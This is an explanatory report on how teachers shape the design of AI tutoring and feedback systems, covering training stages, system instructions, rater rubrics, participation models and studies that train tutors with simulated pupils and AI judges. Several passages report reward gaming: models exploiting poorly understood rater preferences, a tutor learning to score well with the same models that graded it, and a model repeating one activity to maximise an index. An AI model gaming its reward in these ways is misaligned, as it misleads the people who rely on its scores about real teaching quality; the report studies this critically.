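# Teachers' influence on the design of AI tutoring and feedback systems

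## How an AI tutor is built and where teaching decisions are made

An AI tutor is a computer system that holds a teaching conversation with a learner. An AI feedback system comments on or marks learners' work. Schools have used software for both jobs for decades, but most current products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, that a company trains on vast data and others then adapt to many uses. Only a few companies make such models. Teachers, education authorities and the makers of classroom software usually get involved after a model has been trained, and what they can still change depends on how the parts of the product fit together.

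One small teaching decision is what to do when a pupil gives the right answer. The tutor can ask another question to find out whether the pupil understands or guessed, or it can let the pupil move on. Good teachers choose differently for different pupils, and sometimes for the same pupil at different times.

In May and June 2025, the mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching, in five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and a qualified teacher checked every draft before it was sent. In an interview for *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025), one of these teachers described how the model would respond to a right answer by offering to "dig a little deeper" when the pupil only wanted to know, "Can I go now?" Adjusting the pace of the conversation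 accounted for 44.3% of the teachers' edits.

Eedi's written instructions to the model were inconsistent about whether the pupil should stay in the session. Under one instruction, the model was to end the session once the pupil had resolved the misconception or guessed the correct answer. Under another, it could either return such a pupil to the lesson or dig deeper, in case the answer was a lucky guess. The model therefore had to choose, and its training in Socratic teaching (teaching by questions) presumably made it more likely to ask another question. The supervising teacher could then delete that question. People at several earlier stages could have decided whether the pupil should stay, with very different amounts of effort.

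### What the developer fixes before release

Upstream decisions are the ones the model's developer makes before release, about data, training and internal tests. Downstream decisions are the ones tool makers, education authorities, schools and teachers make after release.

Pretraining is the first upstream stage and by far the largest. The developer runs a huge collection of text through the model, which learns to predict each next fragment from the ones before it. The computer keeps adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) note in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that these collections run to billions of words, mostly scraped from the internet, and that only large technology companies and a few rich institutions can afford the work. Changing a choice made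 at this stage means repeating much of the work.

Nobody deliberately makes teaching decisions at this stage, but the text collected for pretraining still affects the curriculum, because it determines which subjects, languages and versions of a topic the model handles well. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops Google ran in the UK with 60 learners and 34 educators, mostly secondary teachers of science and mathematics. Both groups complained that tutors, human or artificial, did not know the details of particular syllabuses and exam boards. Pretraining gives the model much of what it needs to recognise that the pupil's answer is right, but no policy on what to do next.

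If a model learns how to tutor before a product is built on it, it does so in post-training, the later stage in which the developer shapes how the model behaves. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations collected by the developer. The usual aim is a "helpful" assistant, but Jurenka and colleagues point out that this helpfulness often works against learning, since a pupil who asks for the homework answer gets it. For an early teaching model, LearnLM-Tutor, they therefore mixed machine-written dialogues with a small number of "golden conversations" that they wrote with teachers. The more human examples did most to improve the model's manner, including how to encourage pupils, how to offer guidance unprompted, and when to pause, which is similar to knowing when to stop asking questions. The more synthetic examples helped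 it spot and correct mistakes. A few teachers' habits can therefore spread to the products built on a model.

Supervised fine-tuning needs far less computing than pretraining, but it is still expensive for a model with billions of parameters. A bigger problem is that the gains don't last. One version of Google's tutor far outperformed the general model it was built on. When the team repeated much the same training on a newer general model, the tutor's lead over that model, given good written instructions, was much smaller. By December 2024, the LearnLM team (2024) had concluded that fine-tuning a model separately for each application was impractical because of cost, maintenance and the speed at which general models improve. *TeachLM* (2025) cites the same overhead but still uses post-training, with records of real learning as the data.

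Most developers add a further step in which raters compare or score the model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements, then uses its scores to train the first model further. The LearnLM team found this significantly more effective than training on examples alone, because raters can pick up fine differences in how well the model follows its instructions over a long conversation. According to Suresh and colleagues, the raters are typically crowd workers or contractors who fill in online questionnaires, and the development team sets the aims.

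The criteria used to rate replies therefore matter a great deal. One line in a rubric, a written list of criteria by which people or programs score answers, can determine whether a tutor lets a pupil leave when the pupil is ready to. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), which compares human and AI tutors, raters had to prefer the tutor that was making better progress with the question, and the guidance listed making a pupil repeat steps as a fault. A tutor trained on ratings like these will tend to let the pupil go, while one trained on ratings that reward a check for understanding will tend to ask again. Teachers could write such criteria, but asking them which reply they prefer may not be enough. In Stanford HAI's *Language Models in the Classroom* (2025), the instructors and students of a Stanford course on language technology for teachers warn that a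 reply teachers prefer is not necessarily sound teaching, and that models learn to exploit preferences that developers have poorly understood.

Google responded to these difficulties by no longer training the model on one idea of good teaching. After hearing from schools, software companies and government agencies, the LearnLM team judged that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures, and best left to the developer or teacher who uses the model. Each training conversation now opened with written instructions describing the teaching that followed, and the model learned to follow them. Under this approach, upstream training mainly determines how reliably the model applies someone else's view of when to move on. The Eedi trial suggests that the model still follows something like a view of its own when the instructions leave room.

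The name "post-training" causes confusion in schools, where people reasonably take it to mean whatever happens after training. Post-training is itself training, and it changes the model's parameters. A teacher who uploads a syllabus, rewrites the tutor's directions or corrects a bad reply is using a finished model, and its parameters stay the same. The teacher's corrections can change the model only if the developer later collects them as training data. By contrast, a tool maker that fine-tunes a licensed model is doing post-training.

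### What others can change after release

The easiest way to change a tutor is through its system instructions, which are written directions that a developer or teacher gives a finished model before the pupil's first message. They take precedence over what the pupil types later. One example from the LearnLM team is "If the user has answered 3 questions correctly, move to the next topic". A teacher with access to the instructions could add that in a minute, and it would apply from the next conversation.

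Study mode, the tutoring setting that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, runs on system instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. OpenAI chose this method because instructions are quick to revise, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour in return. At launch, it said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. That would help teachers by making the tutor more consistent, but it would also put teaching decisions inside the model, where schools cannot edit them.

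Whoever writes an AI tutor's instructions has to state what the tutor should do and when, along with the exceptions. In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues found that most good teaching was too subtle to capture this way and that the results were erratic. Models have since become much better at following instructions, but that doesn't help when the instructions conflict, as Eedi's did.

Retrieval supplies the model with content by fetching passages from chosen materials when it answers. Google built an early example, ShiffBot, around Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube. The tool looked up the relevant parts of Shiffman's video lectures and sent students to them, whereas a model without retrieval would have answered from its general knowledge. Whoever picks the materials decides much of the curriculum. Choosing, preparing and updating them takes work, but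 the model needs no extra training. Retrieval can offer our pupil a harder problem from the right textbook, but it doesn't determine whether the pupil has to do it.

Teaching decisions are often built into the product, the ordinary software that a tool maker wraps around the model. In the experiment that *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes, a conventional program, not the language model, checked whether the learner's equation was correct. While it was wrong, the program had the model ask guiding questions for up to six replies, a limit that someone had chosen. After that, the instructions changed and the model had to state the answer and explain it. The chat closed after the eighth reply. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends this arrangement as a principle for programming lessons. It argues that a program that runs and tests the student's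 code should judge correctness, and that fixed software should make the binding decision to withhold a solution, because language models are unreliable judges.

A model can also end a session too early, the opposite of the problem Eedi's pupils met. In trial runs for *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (2025), AI tutors working with simulated programming students were overconfident and stopped before finding gaps in what the students knew. The researchers gave the decision to a second language model that could see all the information available to both the tutor and the student. This works with simulated students, but no classroom product has the same access to what a real child knows.

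Some products also let software choose among teachers' instructions. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch homework tutor for which education experts wrote the basic instructions and some strict rules. A language model then produced variations, experts checked them, and a small program learned to pick one of 20 sets according to subject and topic. It learned from another language model's scores of each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the student showed understanding. In simulated mathematics sessions, the program came to favour a "Feynman" strategy, in which the student does the explaining and the tutor tends to ask another question. In simulation it scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the experts' single fixed set of instructions. With 359 real students in March and April 2026, there was almost no difference (0.565 against 0.569). In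 this design, whoever chose and weighted the 14 features makes the teaching decision, rather than the experts who wrote the instructions.

Teachers make the last decisions in the classroom. They decide whether pupils use the tool, for which work and for how long, and sometimes edit its instructions. Even these choices can be reduced to a school's decision to allow or ban the tool. After Google opened Gemini to school pupils of all ages in August 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) found schools struggling to decide whether to allow it. On November 3 Google announced that it was putting Guided Learning, its step-by-step tutor, into Google Classroom worldwide (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Companies and ministries often answer worries about such tools by promising a human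 in the loop, meaning a person who reviews what the system produces and can change or stop it. Eedi's supervising teachers had full power to do this, one message at a time.

### Tutors that people wrote by hand

Before foundation models, the people who built an AI tutor wrote out how it would teach. Researchers call these older programs intelligent tutoring systems. The best known, Carnegie Mellon University's Cognitive Tutors, used a set of rules to model how competent students solve a problem, and compared each step a pupil took with those rules. By 2009, more than 2,600 American schools used the tutors. Writing the rules required skilled AI programmers.

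The Cognitive Tutor Authoring Tools (CTAT) removed the need for programming, as *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) explains. The tutor's author lays out the exercise by dragging and dropping, then solves the problem as a pupil would. CTAT records the solution as a "behaviour graph", a map whose branches are acceptable ways to solve the problem. For a sum such as 1/2 + 1/3, one branch might convert to sixths and another to twelfths. The author then generalises the steps so that the tutor accepts them in another order or form, attaches hints to them, and adds branches for common errors, each with its own message. When a pupil works on the problem, the program compares every entry with the graph and responds at once.

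Aleven and colleagues distinguish between a tutor's inner and outer loops. The inner loop helps a pupil within a problem through feedback on steps, hints and error messages. The outer loop chooses the next problem. In CTAT as it stood in 2009, an author controlled the inner loop in detail and set a fixed order of problems for the outer one. The tools did not yet support mastery learning, in which pupils keep practising a skill until they have mastered it. A pupil with the right answer therefore went on to whatever problem the author had put next, and anyone who disagreed with that order could open the file and change it.

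Over 400 people had built tutors with CTAT by then, and in several projects the main tutor authors could not program. Most were not classroom teachers, though, and CTAT's developers had professional designers of teaching materials particularly in mind. Across a range of projects, Aleven and colleagues estimated that the tools cut development costs by a factor of four to eight. Earlier estimates were 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of instruction, and with CTAT it still took roughly 50 to 100.

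Working teachers wrote some of the help in ASSISTments, a free homework platform from Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Its practice sets, called skill builders, cover more than 200 skills, from adding whole numbers to solving quadratic equations, and a pupil practises each skill until getting three problems right in a row. In ASSISTments a program enforces this rule, which is stricter than Google's sample instruction, where the three correct answers need not be in a row. Staff at the institute wrote hints for the skill builders but not for the textbook exercises that teachers also assigned. In the 2017–18 school year, only 38,194 of the 132,738 different problems that teachers assigned had any help attached, according to Patikorn and Heffernan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Crowd-Sourcing On-Demand Assistance from Teachers in Online Learning Platforms*.

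The platform let only a problem's owner add hints, so Chris LeSiege, a teacher in Gorham, Maine, worked on his own, copying each textbook problem and writing hints on the copy. The copies were private, so no other class could see his hints. His work prompted the team to build TeacherASSIST, which lets any teacher add a hint or a full explanation while choosing homework. Over three years, teachers wrote 40,292 hints and explanations for 25,957 problems. The work was unevenly spread, with 14 teachers writing more than a thousand each. The platform shared the work of a few trusted teachers with other classes. In two randomised experiments, pupils who got this help did better on the next problem than pupils who could only see the answer.

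This kind of authorship has two features with no easy equivalent in a foundation model. A teacher's own pupils always received that teacher's hint, whatever experiment was running. Each hint was separate and readable, so a bad one could be found and fixed without changing the others. Writing them is slow for the same reason, since each hint belongs to a single problem and every new problem adds work. Teachers told the designers that explanations were quick to write but hints were hard, because in many topics it is difficult to hint without giving the answer away. The designers left out step-by-step breakdowns as too time-consuming.

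Researchers disagree about how well the older systems worked. Aleven and colleagues cite many studies in which Cognitive Tutors for school mathematics improved learning, while Jurenka and colleagues describe the evidence for intelligent tutoring systems in general as mixed and methodologically weak. Both groups had a product of their own in the field. Jurenka and colleagues also argue that a foundation model working from written instructions resembles the old systems, because both are limited by how well someone has described teaching in writing. The foundation model is quicker to build and can respond to pupils its author did not anticipate, but it follows its author's instructions less reliably.

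### Degrees of influence

Participation can range from answering a survey to running the project. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation in public decisions on a ladder, by how much power they gave citizens. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on that ladder and similar work to distinguish four modes of participation in designing AI. The examples in the last column apply these modes to the pupil with the right answer.

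| Mode | What participants do | In a school |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State preferences | A company surveys teachers on whether its tutor asks too many follow-up questions |
| Inclusion | Discuss options that others have drawn up | A panel of teachers debates three stopping rules that the company has drafted |
| Collaboration | Help create the options | Teachers and engineers write stopping rules together and try them in lessons; the company picks one |
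| Ownership | Decide the outcome and how the design process runs | A group of mathematics departments decides what the tutor is for, sets its rules and may conclude that pupils don't need one |

Co-design, in which designers and a tool's future users work together from the definition of the problem onwards, belongs at the collaborative end or beyond it. How teachers are involved can differ between decisions in the same project. Teachers in ASSISTments controlled their own hints, but the researchers decided the design of TeacherASSIST after interviewing them.

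Participatory AI projects usually only consult people. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that called their methods participatory. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, such as its type or what it should optimise, and eight involved them in setting the system's purpose. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once. None of the 80 let participants rule out AI, partly because the sample contained only AI projects. The sample was also limited to projects whose leaders cared enough about participation to write about it.

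Suresh and colleagues consider the ratings used to train a reward model to be consultation too. They argue that a model meant for every use limits how much any one community can decide about it. They would place more of the decisions in a middle layer they call the "subfloor", which consists of shared models, data, tests and rules for one field. It would be built on a foundation model and governed by people in that field.

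Stanford HAI wants students, administrators and parents involved alongside teachers from the start, not once a product is in use. Education ministries, which set curricula and examinations in many countries, also have a claim to be involved, as do teachers' unions, since an AI tutor changes their members' work. These groups have different interests. A ministry may want the syllabus covered by May, a parent may want proof of understanding, and a union may ask who is paid to read the transcripts. Pupils have the most at stake but the least say. One researcher on social-welfare systems told Delgado and colleagues that children are stakeholders without agency, "because by law they're not capable of making decisions". What pupils want is also an uncertain guide to what helps them learn. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* reports that students using a classroom assistant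 that never showed them finished code consistently wanted more directness than was good for them. Eedi did leave one decision to its pupils, instructing its model to let them go if they asked.

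## Teachers' judgement as training data

To train a model on teachers' judgement, a developer has to convert it into example conversations, choices between replies, or a score that a program can calculate. Each conversion loses some of that judgement, and the developer usually decides which parts. Google described the process in detail for LearnLM-Tutor, its 2024 teaching model. It has since changed its method, and its accounts of later Gemini models contain far less about teachers.

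### From workshops to principles

Jurenka and colleagues started with the workshops for 60 learners and 34 educators. Small groups talked about how they learned or taught, then imagined a struggling learner and discussed how AI might help or make things worse. Educators worried about invented facts, cheating, long blocks of text pitched at the wrong level, and pupils coming to depend on AI. Two researchers then sorted the groups' notes into themes.

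In the next round, three adults took an online Python course while members of the team pretended to be their AI tutor in a chat window. The team also interviewed six teachers and academics who specialised in AI and learning. It drew six principles for any tutor, human or artificial, from its conversations with educators. A tutor should not give solutions away too early. It should explain things simply, go step by step, encourage learners, notice when they are struggling, and ask questions to find out what they understand.

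These principles support asking the pupil with the right answer another question, in case the answer was a guess. None of them covers when to stop asking questions. The educators may well have had views on that, but a principle short enough for a list leaves out most of the conditions under which a teacher would apply it. Of the four modes of participation, this was mostly consultation, because participants described their needs and worries and the researchers decided which of them became principles.

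Daniel Shiffman had more influence over ShiffBot, the programming assistant that Google built around his teaching, because he helped work out what the tool should do as well as saying whether he liked it. The team interviewed him and his students and watched his classes. He wanted the tool to fit closely with his materials, so it ran inside the code editor he uses in class and in his videos. The developers also tried to make it copy his teaching style and encouraging tone.

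LearnLM-Tutor adopted ShiffBot's guiding principles, such as helping learners find their own answers, but not Shiffman's personality or style. That is understandable in a model meant for everyone. But a teacher's style involves a good deal of judgement, such as when to press a student and when to let something go, and a handful of principles seem unlikely to convey it.

### Who wrote the example conversations

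A model cannot imitate a list of principles, so Google needed example conversations that applied them. It trained five successive versions of the tutor, each on a different mixture of examples.

| Material | Who wrote the tutor's side | Versions that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats between paid tutors and learners | Teaching experts whom Google recruited online | First and second |
| Role-play between two AI models | An AI model following strategies from the researchers, who filtered and edited the results | Second to fifth |
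| School mathematics problems turned into dialogue | AI models working from solutions that people had written | Third to fifth |
| Golden conversations | Teachers and the Google team, with some AI drafting | A tenth of them in the third, all in the fourth, double weight in the fifth |
| Safety examples for teaching | The Google team | Most of them in the fourth, all in the fifth |

Google collected 100 transcripts of paid 45-minute chats in which teaching experts helped learners to master the content of an educational video, but the transcripts failed as training data. Both sides typed at once, so messages appeared out of order. Some participants discussed their pay, tutors often talked about their own feelings, and not every expert was good at teaching by chat. Google stopped training on the transcripts after the second version of its tutor, and experts' average rating of the tutor's teaching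 then rose from 0.59 to 0.89. However, Google added the mathematics dialogues and the first golden conversations at the same time, so it is unclear which change raised the ratings.

Teachers' judgement reached the final model mainly through the golden conversations. The team wrote a rubric for these, setting out a lesson, a sketch of the learner and the behaviours to include, such as suggesting a suitable quiz question. Teachers and the team then wrote a small number of conversations to fit it. This was collaboration, but only within a list of behaviours the team had chosen. The team also decided how much weight the conversations carried, and doubled it for the last version, which gave the teachers' examples more influence.

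### What averaging does to disagreement

LearnLM-Tutor learned only from examples. Google had not yet trained a reward model on preferences about teaching, and Jurenka and colleagues explained why this was difficult. Several replies may be equally good at the same point in a lesson, and raters disagree even on simpler matters. It is also unclear whether to ask learners, teachers or both, and how to combine their answers if they differ.

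Their own tests supported this. Teaching experts judged individual tutor messages on nine qualities, and only messages rated by at least three experts counted. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.36 for LearnLM-Tutor's messages and 0.33 for the ordinary Gemini model's. Experts agreed fairly well on whether a message explained a concept clearly (0.66), but hardly at all on whether the tutor had identified the pupil's goal (0.03) or was keeping track of the pupil's motivation (0.02). Raters can judge an explanation by reading it, but they mostly have to guess a pupil's goals and motivation from a few typed lines.

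A reward model has to turn such judgements into a single score for each reply. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, it is about 73%. During training, a program adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the score gap that fits is ln(p / (1 − p)).

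Suppose teachers compare two replies to a pupil who has given the right answer. Reply A asks another question, and reply B lets the pupil move on. In half the cases, the pupil picked the answer from four options after two wrong tries, and 80% of teachers prefer reply A. In the other half, the pupil explained every step, and only 30% prefer reply A. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the arithmetic a reward model would do.

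| What the training data record | Teachers who prefer another question | Reward gap (A minus B) | What the tutor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer and the two replies | 55% | 0.20 | Ask another question, whoever the pupil is |
| Also that the pupil guessed | 80% | 1.39 | Ask another question |
| Also that the pupil explained every step | 30% | −0.85 | Let the pupil move on |

Most of the teachers agreed in each case, but their choice depended on the pupil, so pooling the cases makes them look almost evenly split. A tutor trained on the pooled data would do what 80% of the teachers wanted for the pupil who guessed, but only what 30% wanted for the pupil who explained, an average of 55%. If the data recorded whether the pupil guessed or explained, the average would be 75%, with no change in the teachers' views.

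Further training can make this worse. The model learns to produce the higher-scoring reply, and with enough training even a lead of 0.20 can produce a tutor that nearly always asks another question. The result also depends on the mix of pupils in the data. If pupils who explained every step were three times as common as those who guessed, the pooled share would fall to 42.5%, and the tutor would learn to let both groups move on. A school whose pupils differ from the majority in the data gets a tutor that follows a rule suited to other pupils.

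Recording more context does not remove all disagreement. In the example, 20% of the teachers would still disagree with the tutor in one case and 30% in the other. Some may have noticed something that nobody recorded, such as a pupil who always freezes when questioned. Others may hold a different view of teaching, which a single score for each reply cannot represent.

### Teaching data inside Gemini

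Google avoided part of this problem in December 2024, when it began to open each training conversation with a written teaching instruction. According to *LearnLM*, raters labelled the model's replies by how well they followed that instruction, and Google trained a reward model on the labels. The instruction supplies some of the missing context, so two teachers who disagree about when pupils should move on can still agree on whether a tutor followed "let pupils go once they can explain the answer".

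It also changes the raters' job from judging what good teaching is to judging only whether a reply did what somebody else had asked for. The method makes the ratings more consistent but removes the raters' own opinions, and it works for teachers only if a teacher, or somebody who has listened to one, later writes the instructions.

Google also changed when it added teaching data. It had built LearnLM-Tutor by taking a Gemini model that had already been through post-training and training it further on the conversations in the table above. Now it mixed its teaching data into Gemini's own post-training, at all three stages: supervised fine-tuning, the reward model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and learns to favour those that score well. Google calls this co-training. It was meant to avoid the damage that further training can do to a finished model's other abilities,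 and it made the teaching model easier to keep up to date as Gemini changed. An instruction marked each tutoring conversation as such, so these examples did not conflict with the ordinary ones in which an assistant simply answers.

Google put some of the improvements into Gemini 2.0, the general model it released the same month. Every developer who uses Gemini therefore gets some effect from the teaching data, but the teachers' contribution is harder to trace. For LearnLM-Tutor, a reader can at least see which materials teachers wrote and when Google gave those materials more weight, whereas Gemini's teaching examples are mixed with data for everything else the model does.

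There is little public information about the later models. At its 2025 developer conference, Google announced that it was "infusing LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5" (*Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*). Its web page on LearnLM credits collaboration "with experts in education" and says the improvements are now available directly in Gemini. The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers post-training in two paragraphs, which mention better data at all three stages, more computing power for reinforcement learning, and use of the model itself to help control quality, but do not mention teaching.

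The evidence for 2026 is mostly inference. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) chose Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for an audit of AI tutoring because the Gemini family incorporates LearnLM. It cites Google's earlier work for this, so it confirms the lineage but adds nothing about the training data. None of these documents gives the share of teaching data in the mixture, who wrote it, or whether the raters were teachers. A school that uses a current Gemini model can reasonably assume that somebody's judgement about teaching went into it, but cannot find out whose judgement it was.

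### Teachers as paid raters

Google has published more about the people who tested its tutors than about those who supplied training data. In 2024 it recruited testers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Jurenka and colleagues required a 99% approval rate, at least 20 earlier studies and fluent English. Certain rating tasks also required teaching expertise or a postgraduate degree in the subject. People who played learners in chats with the tutors earned £15 an hour and could get a £5 bonus for finishing the session. The experts in the abandoned tutoring chats were also paid, but the description of those chats omits the rate. The description of the golden conversations omits both the number of teachers and their pay.

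Under Google's instructions to raters, an expert first decided whether the tutor should show a certain quality in a given message, such as pointing out a mistake, and then whether it did. Because these were separate questions, a tutor did not lose marks for failing to correct a pupil who had made no mistake. The guidance defined each quality and gave good and bad examples. When experts judged whole conversations, one of the 27 statements they considered was that the tutor "doesn't ask the student too many questions, unproductively withholding information".

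The raters could not change the list, however. The team had drawn up the nine qualities and the 27 statements, and if a statement did not fit a conversation, raters could only mark it as not applicable and give a reason. These ratings were used to compare tutors, not to train them. For the training labels of December 2024, *LearnLM* describes the task in one sentence, as rating how well a reply follows its instruction, and calls the people who did it only "raters". On the scale of participation this is consultation, even when the raters are experienced teachers.

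Other companies may rely on the same pool of people. *TeachLM* reports that the learning modes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved very similarly in informal tests. For instance, they often missed the student's situation and relied on multiple-choice questions. One possible explanation in the paper is that the big AI companies probably buy training data from the same suppliers, named as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. This is a guess based on a few dozen conversations with each product, and the paper also points to the limits of written instructions. But if the guess is right, a few suppliers' guidelines could affect how several competing tutors treat the same pupil, and teachers would have no obvious place to object.

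### Learning from recorded lessons

Polygence, an American company that pairs high-school students with tutors who hold or are working towards advanced degrees, had an archive of more than 100,000 hours of real one-to-one tutoring in over 150 subjects. Google had no comparable archive, and Polygence's co-founders argue in *TeachLM* that Google's chats were too noisy to use because the learners were contractors impersonating students. In most Polygence projects, a student worked with one tutor for four to six months. The projects included research papers, podcasts and a cardboard wind tunnel.

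The company transcribed recordings and had an AI model tidy the text. It then trained general models from Google and OpenAI to imitate the tutors. It also trained a model to imitate the students, so that it could test its AI tutors on simulated students. Students contributed close to 30% of the words in sessions with human tutors, compared with 5% to 15% in sessions with models without this training. Human tutors used 72 words on average before letting the student reply, while most of the models used 150 to 300. Training doubled the students' share of the conversation and made conversations 50% longer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated students. The only people who tried the trained tutors were members of the company's team, pretending to be students.

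These recordings contain much of the context that the pooled example lacked, since a tutor decides to move on after hearing everything the student has said in that session. They therefore capture more of a tutor's judgement than a choice between two replies can. Some of it was lost, however, when Polygence removed the tutors' backgrounds, expertise, opinions and personal anecdotes to protect their privacy. By Polygence's own analysis, building rapport and personal guidance took up as much as a quarter of the first session, and some of that must have consisted of the kind of material it removed. Like LearnLM-Tutor after ShiffBot, the model learned from teachers with much of what was personal to them removed.

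The tutors had little say in this. Polygence relied on its terms of use and privacy policy, respected opt-outs, and told participants at the start of each call that it was recording. The company then picked six measures of good tutoring, including the student's share of the talking, the number of questions per turn, and whether the tutor checked a student's coding skills before a coding project. It drew on earlier research and on feedback from users of its own abandoned AI tutor, and it admits that the measures are only rough proxies. None of the four modes of participation really fits the tutors, because they took part as a source of data, even though their work shaped the model more than any workshop could have.

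Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell have set up the National Tutoring Observatory, which aims to collect one million interactions between teachers and students and make them public. Ministries or universities could then train AI tutors on the same material as companies and evaluate them by their own measures. The teachers in the recordings would have more influence only if the Observatory also let them help choose what to collect and how to label it.

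### Simulated pupils and AI judges

Other researchers have replaced nearly all of the people. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model as a mathematics tutor by reinforcement learning, with no human judgements beyond the mathematics problems and their answers. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations with another AI model that played the student. A program then scored each conversation as a whole:

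reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of correct answers when the simulated student tries the problem several times after the conversation, and r_ped is 1 if every AI judge accepts the tutor's teaching and 0 if any judge rejects it. The researchers choose λ, the penalty for a rejection. If the student is right 60% of the time and λ is 0.75, an accepted conversation gets a reward of 0.6 and a rejected one gets −0.15. Training makes the tutor more likely to give the kinds of reply that received higher rewards than the others on the same problem.

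With no penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in 89.5% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With the penalty weight, λ, at 0.75, it gave the answer away in 10.6% of conversations, and the gain was 25.3 points. With λ at 1.5, the figures were 5.4% and 21.2 points. Teachers have long disagreed about how much help is too much. In this system, the answer depends largely on the value of λ and on the researchers' instructions to the AI judges, which looked for leaked answers and unhelpful replies. The formula does not penalise a tutor that keeps questioning a pupil who already understands, unless one of the judges flags it.

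Teachers currently have hardly any role in this route, but it offers them a surprisingly convenient one. A teachers' association or ministry could rewrite the judges' instructions, choose λ and train its own tutor, because the tutor is small and the researchers have published their code. That would be ownership, a mode of participation missing everywhere else in this section. It would require technical staff, computers and some agreement among the members. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also advise caution, since they trained the tutor with only one simulated student and have not tried it with real ones.

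Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, included some human teaching in the data but used AI models to judge it. At each point in a set of mathematics dialogues, they collected replies from a human tutor and three AI models. One model estimated the chance that a student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored the reply against the researchers' own rubric, which covered accuracy, progress and four kinds of guidance. The two scores were weighted equally, and pairs of replies whose combined scores differed by more than 0.1 became training examples. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula as a reward model but doesn't need a separate reward model. It replaces the scores r_A and r_B with how far training has raised or lowered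 the model's own probability of giving each reply.

The simulated student had a 65% chance of answering the trained tutor correctly, against 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. On the rubric, the trained tutor scored 9.37 out of 10, GPT-4o 9.40 and the human tutors 6.97. These figures don't show that the human tutors taught worse, because GPT-4o had supplied many of the good examples and also gave the marks, and the same simulated student was used for both training and testing. The tutor had learned to score well with these two models, which is what the method trains it to do.

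It is unclear who the human tutors were, and therefore whose judgement is in the data. Their replies come from MathDial, a public collection of dialogues between people and a simulated student. Scarlatos and colleagues describe these people as crowd workers playing the role of tutors, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe them as real teachers. Both descriptions may be right, since Google also found its teaching experts on a site for paid online tasks.

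In *CoDAE*, Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) started with students' homework chats with an AI tutor. Many of the chats were poor, with students typing little more than "idk". An AI model rewrote the tutor's side to guide students without giving answers away. The team then fine-tuned four small models on the rewritten chats and on handwritten replies to students who pleaded or made threats. Another AI model judged the results. The closest thing to a teacher's contribution was a set of expert solutions to some of the homework problems.

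All methods that use simulated pupils depend on how believable those pupils are, in both training and testing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review, considers this the field's most overlooked problem. Recent projects try to make simulated pupils more believable. *PEARL* (2026) separates what its simulated student understands from what the student decides to do. *StudentSim* (2026) tested the effect on a chess tutor by changing only the reward. People rated the tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation when it had trained with a simulator built to behave like students in general than when it had trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. These ratings brought human judgement back into the process after training.

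A score based on sound theory can still be wrong. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz used well-known theories of learning to build an index that rates a tutor's plan of five activities from −1 to +1, by how well choices like content difficulty and amount of support suit the learner. They applied it to Gemini's plans for 2,000 invented learners, then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 of these cases, using plans that got the highest possible score. On the 30 cases where Gemini had done worst, the average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42.

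Thirty-one educators also rated the plans on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which ones had changed. The average for the 30 cases fell from 4.46 to 3.03, while the ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. The index scored each activity separately against a fixed description of the learner and did not account for how the learner changes during the lesson. The highest-scoring plan therefore repeated the best activity type five times, and the trained model produced exactly that for every learner. The trained model also described its activities in stock phrases that ignored the individual learner, which may explain part of the fall.

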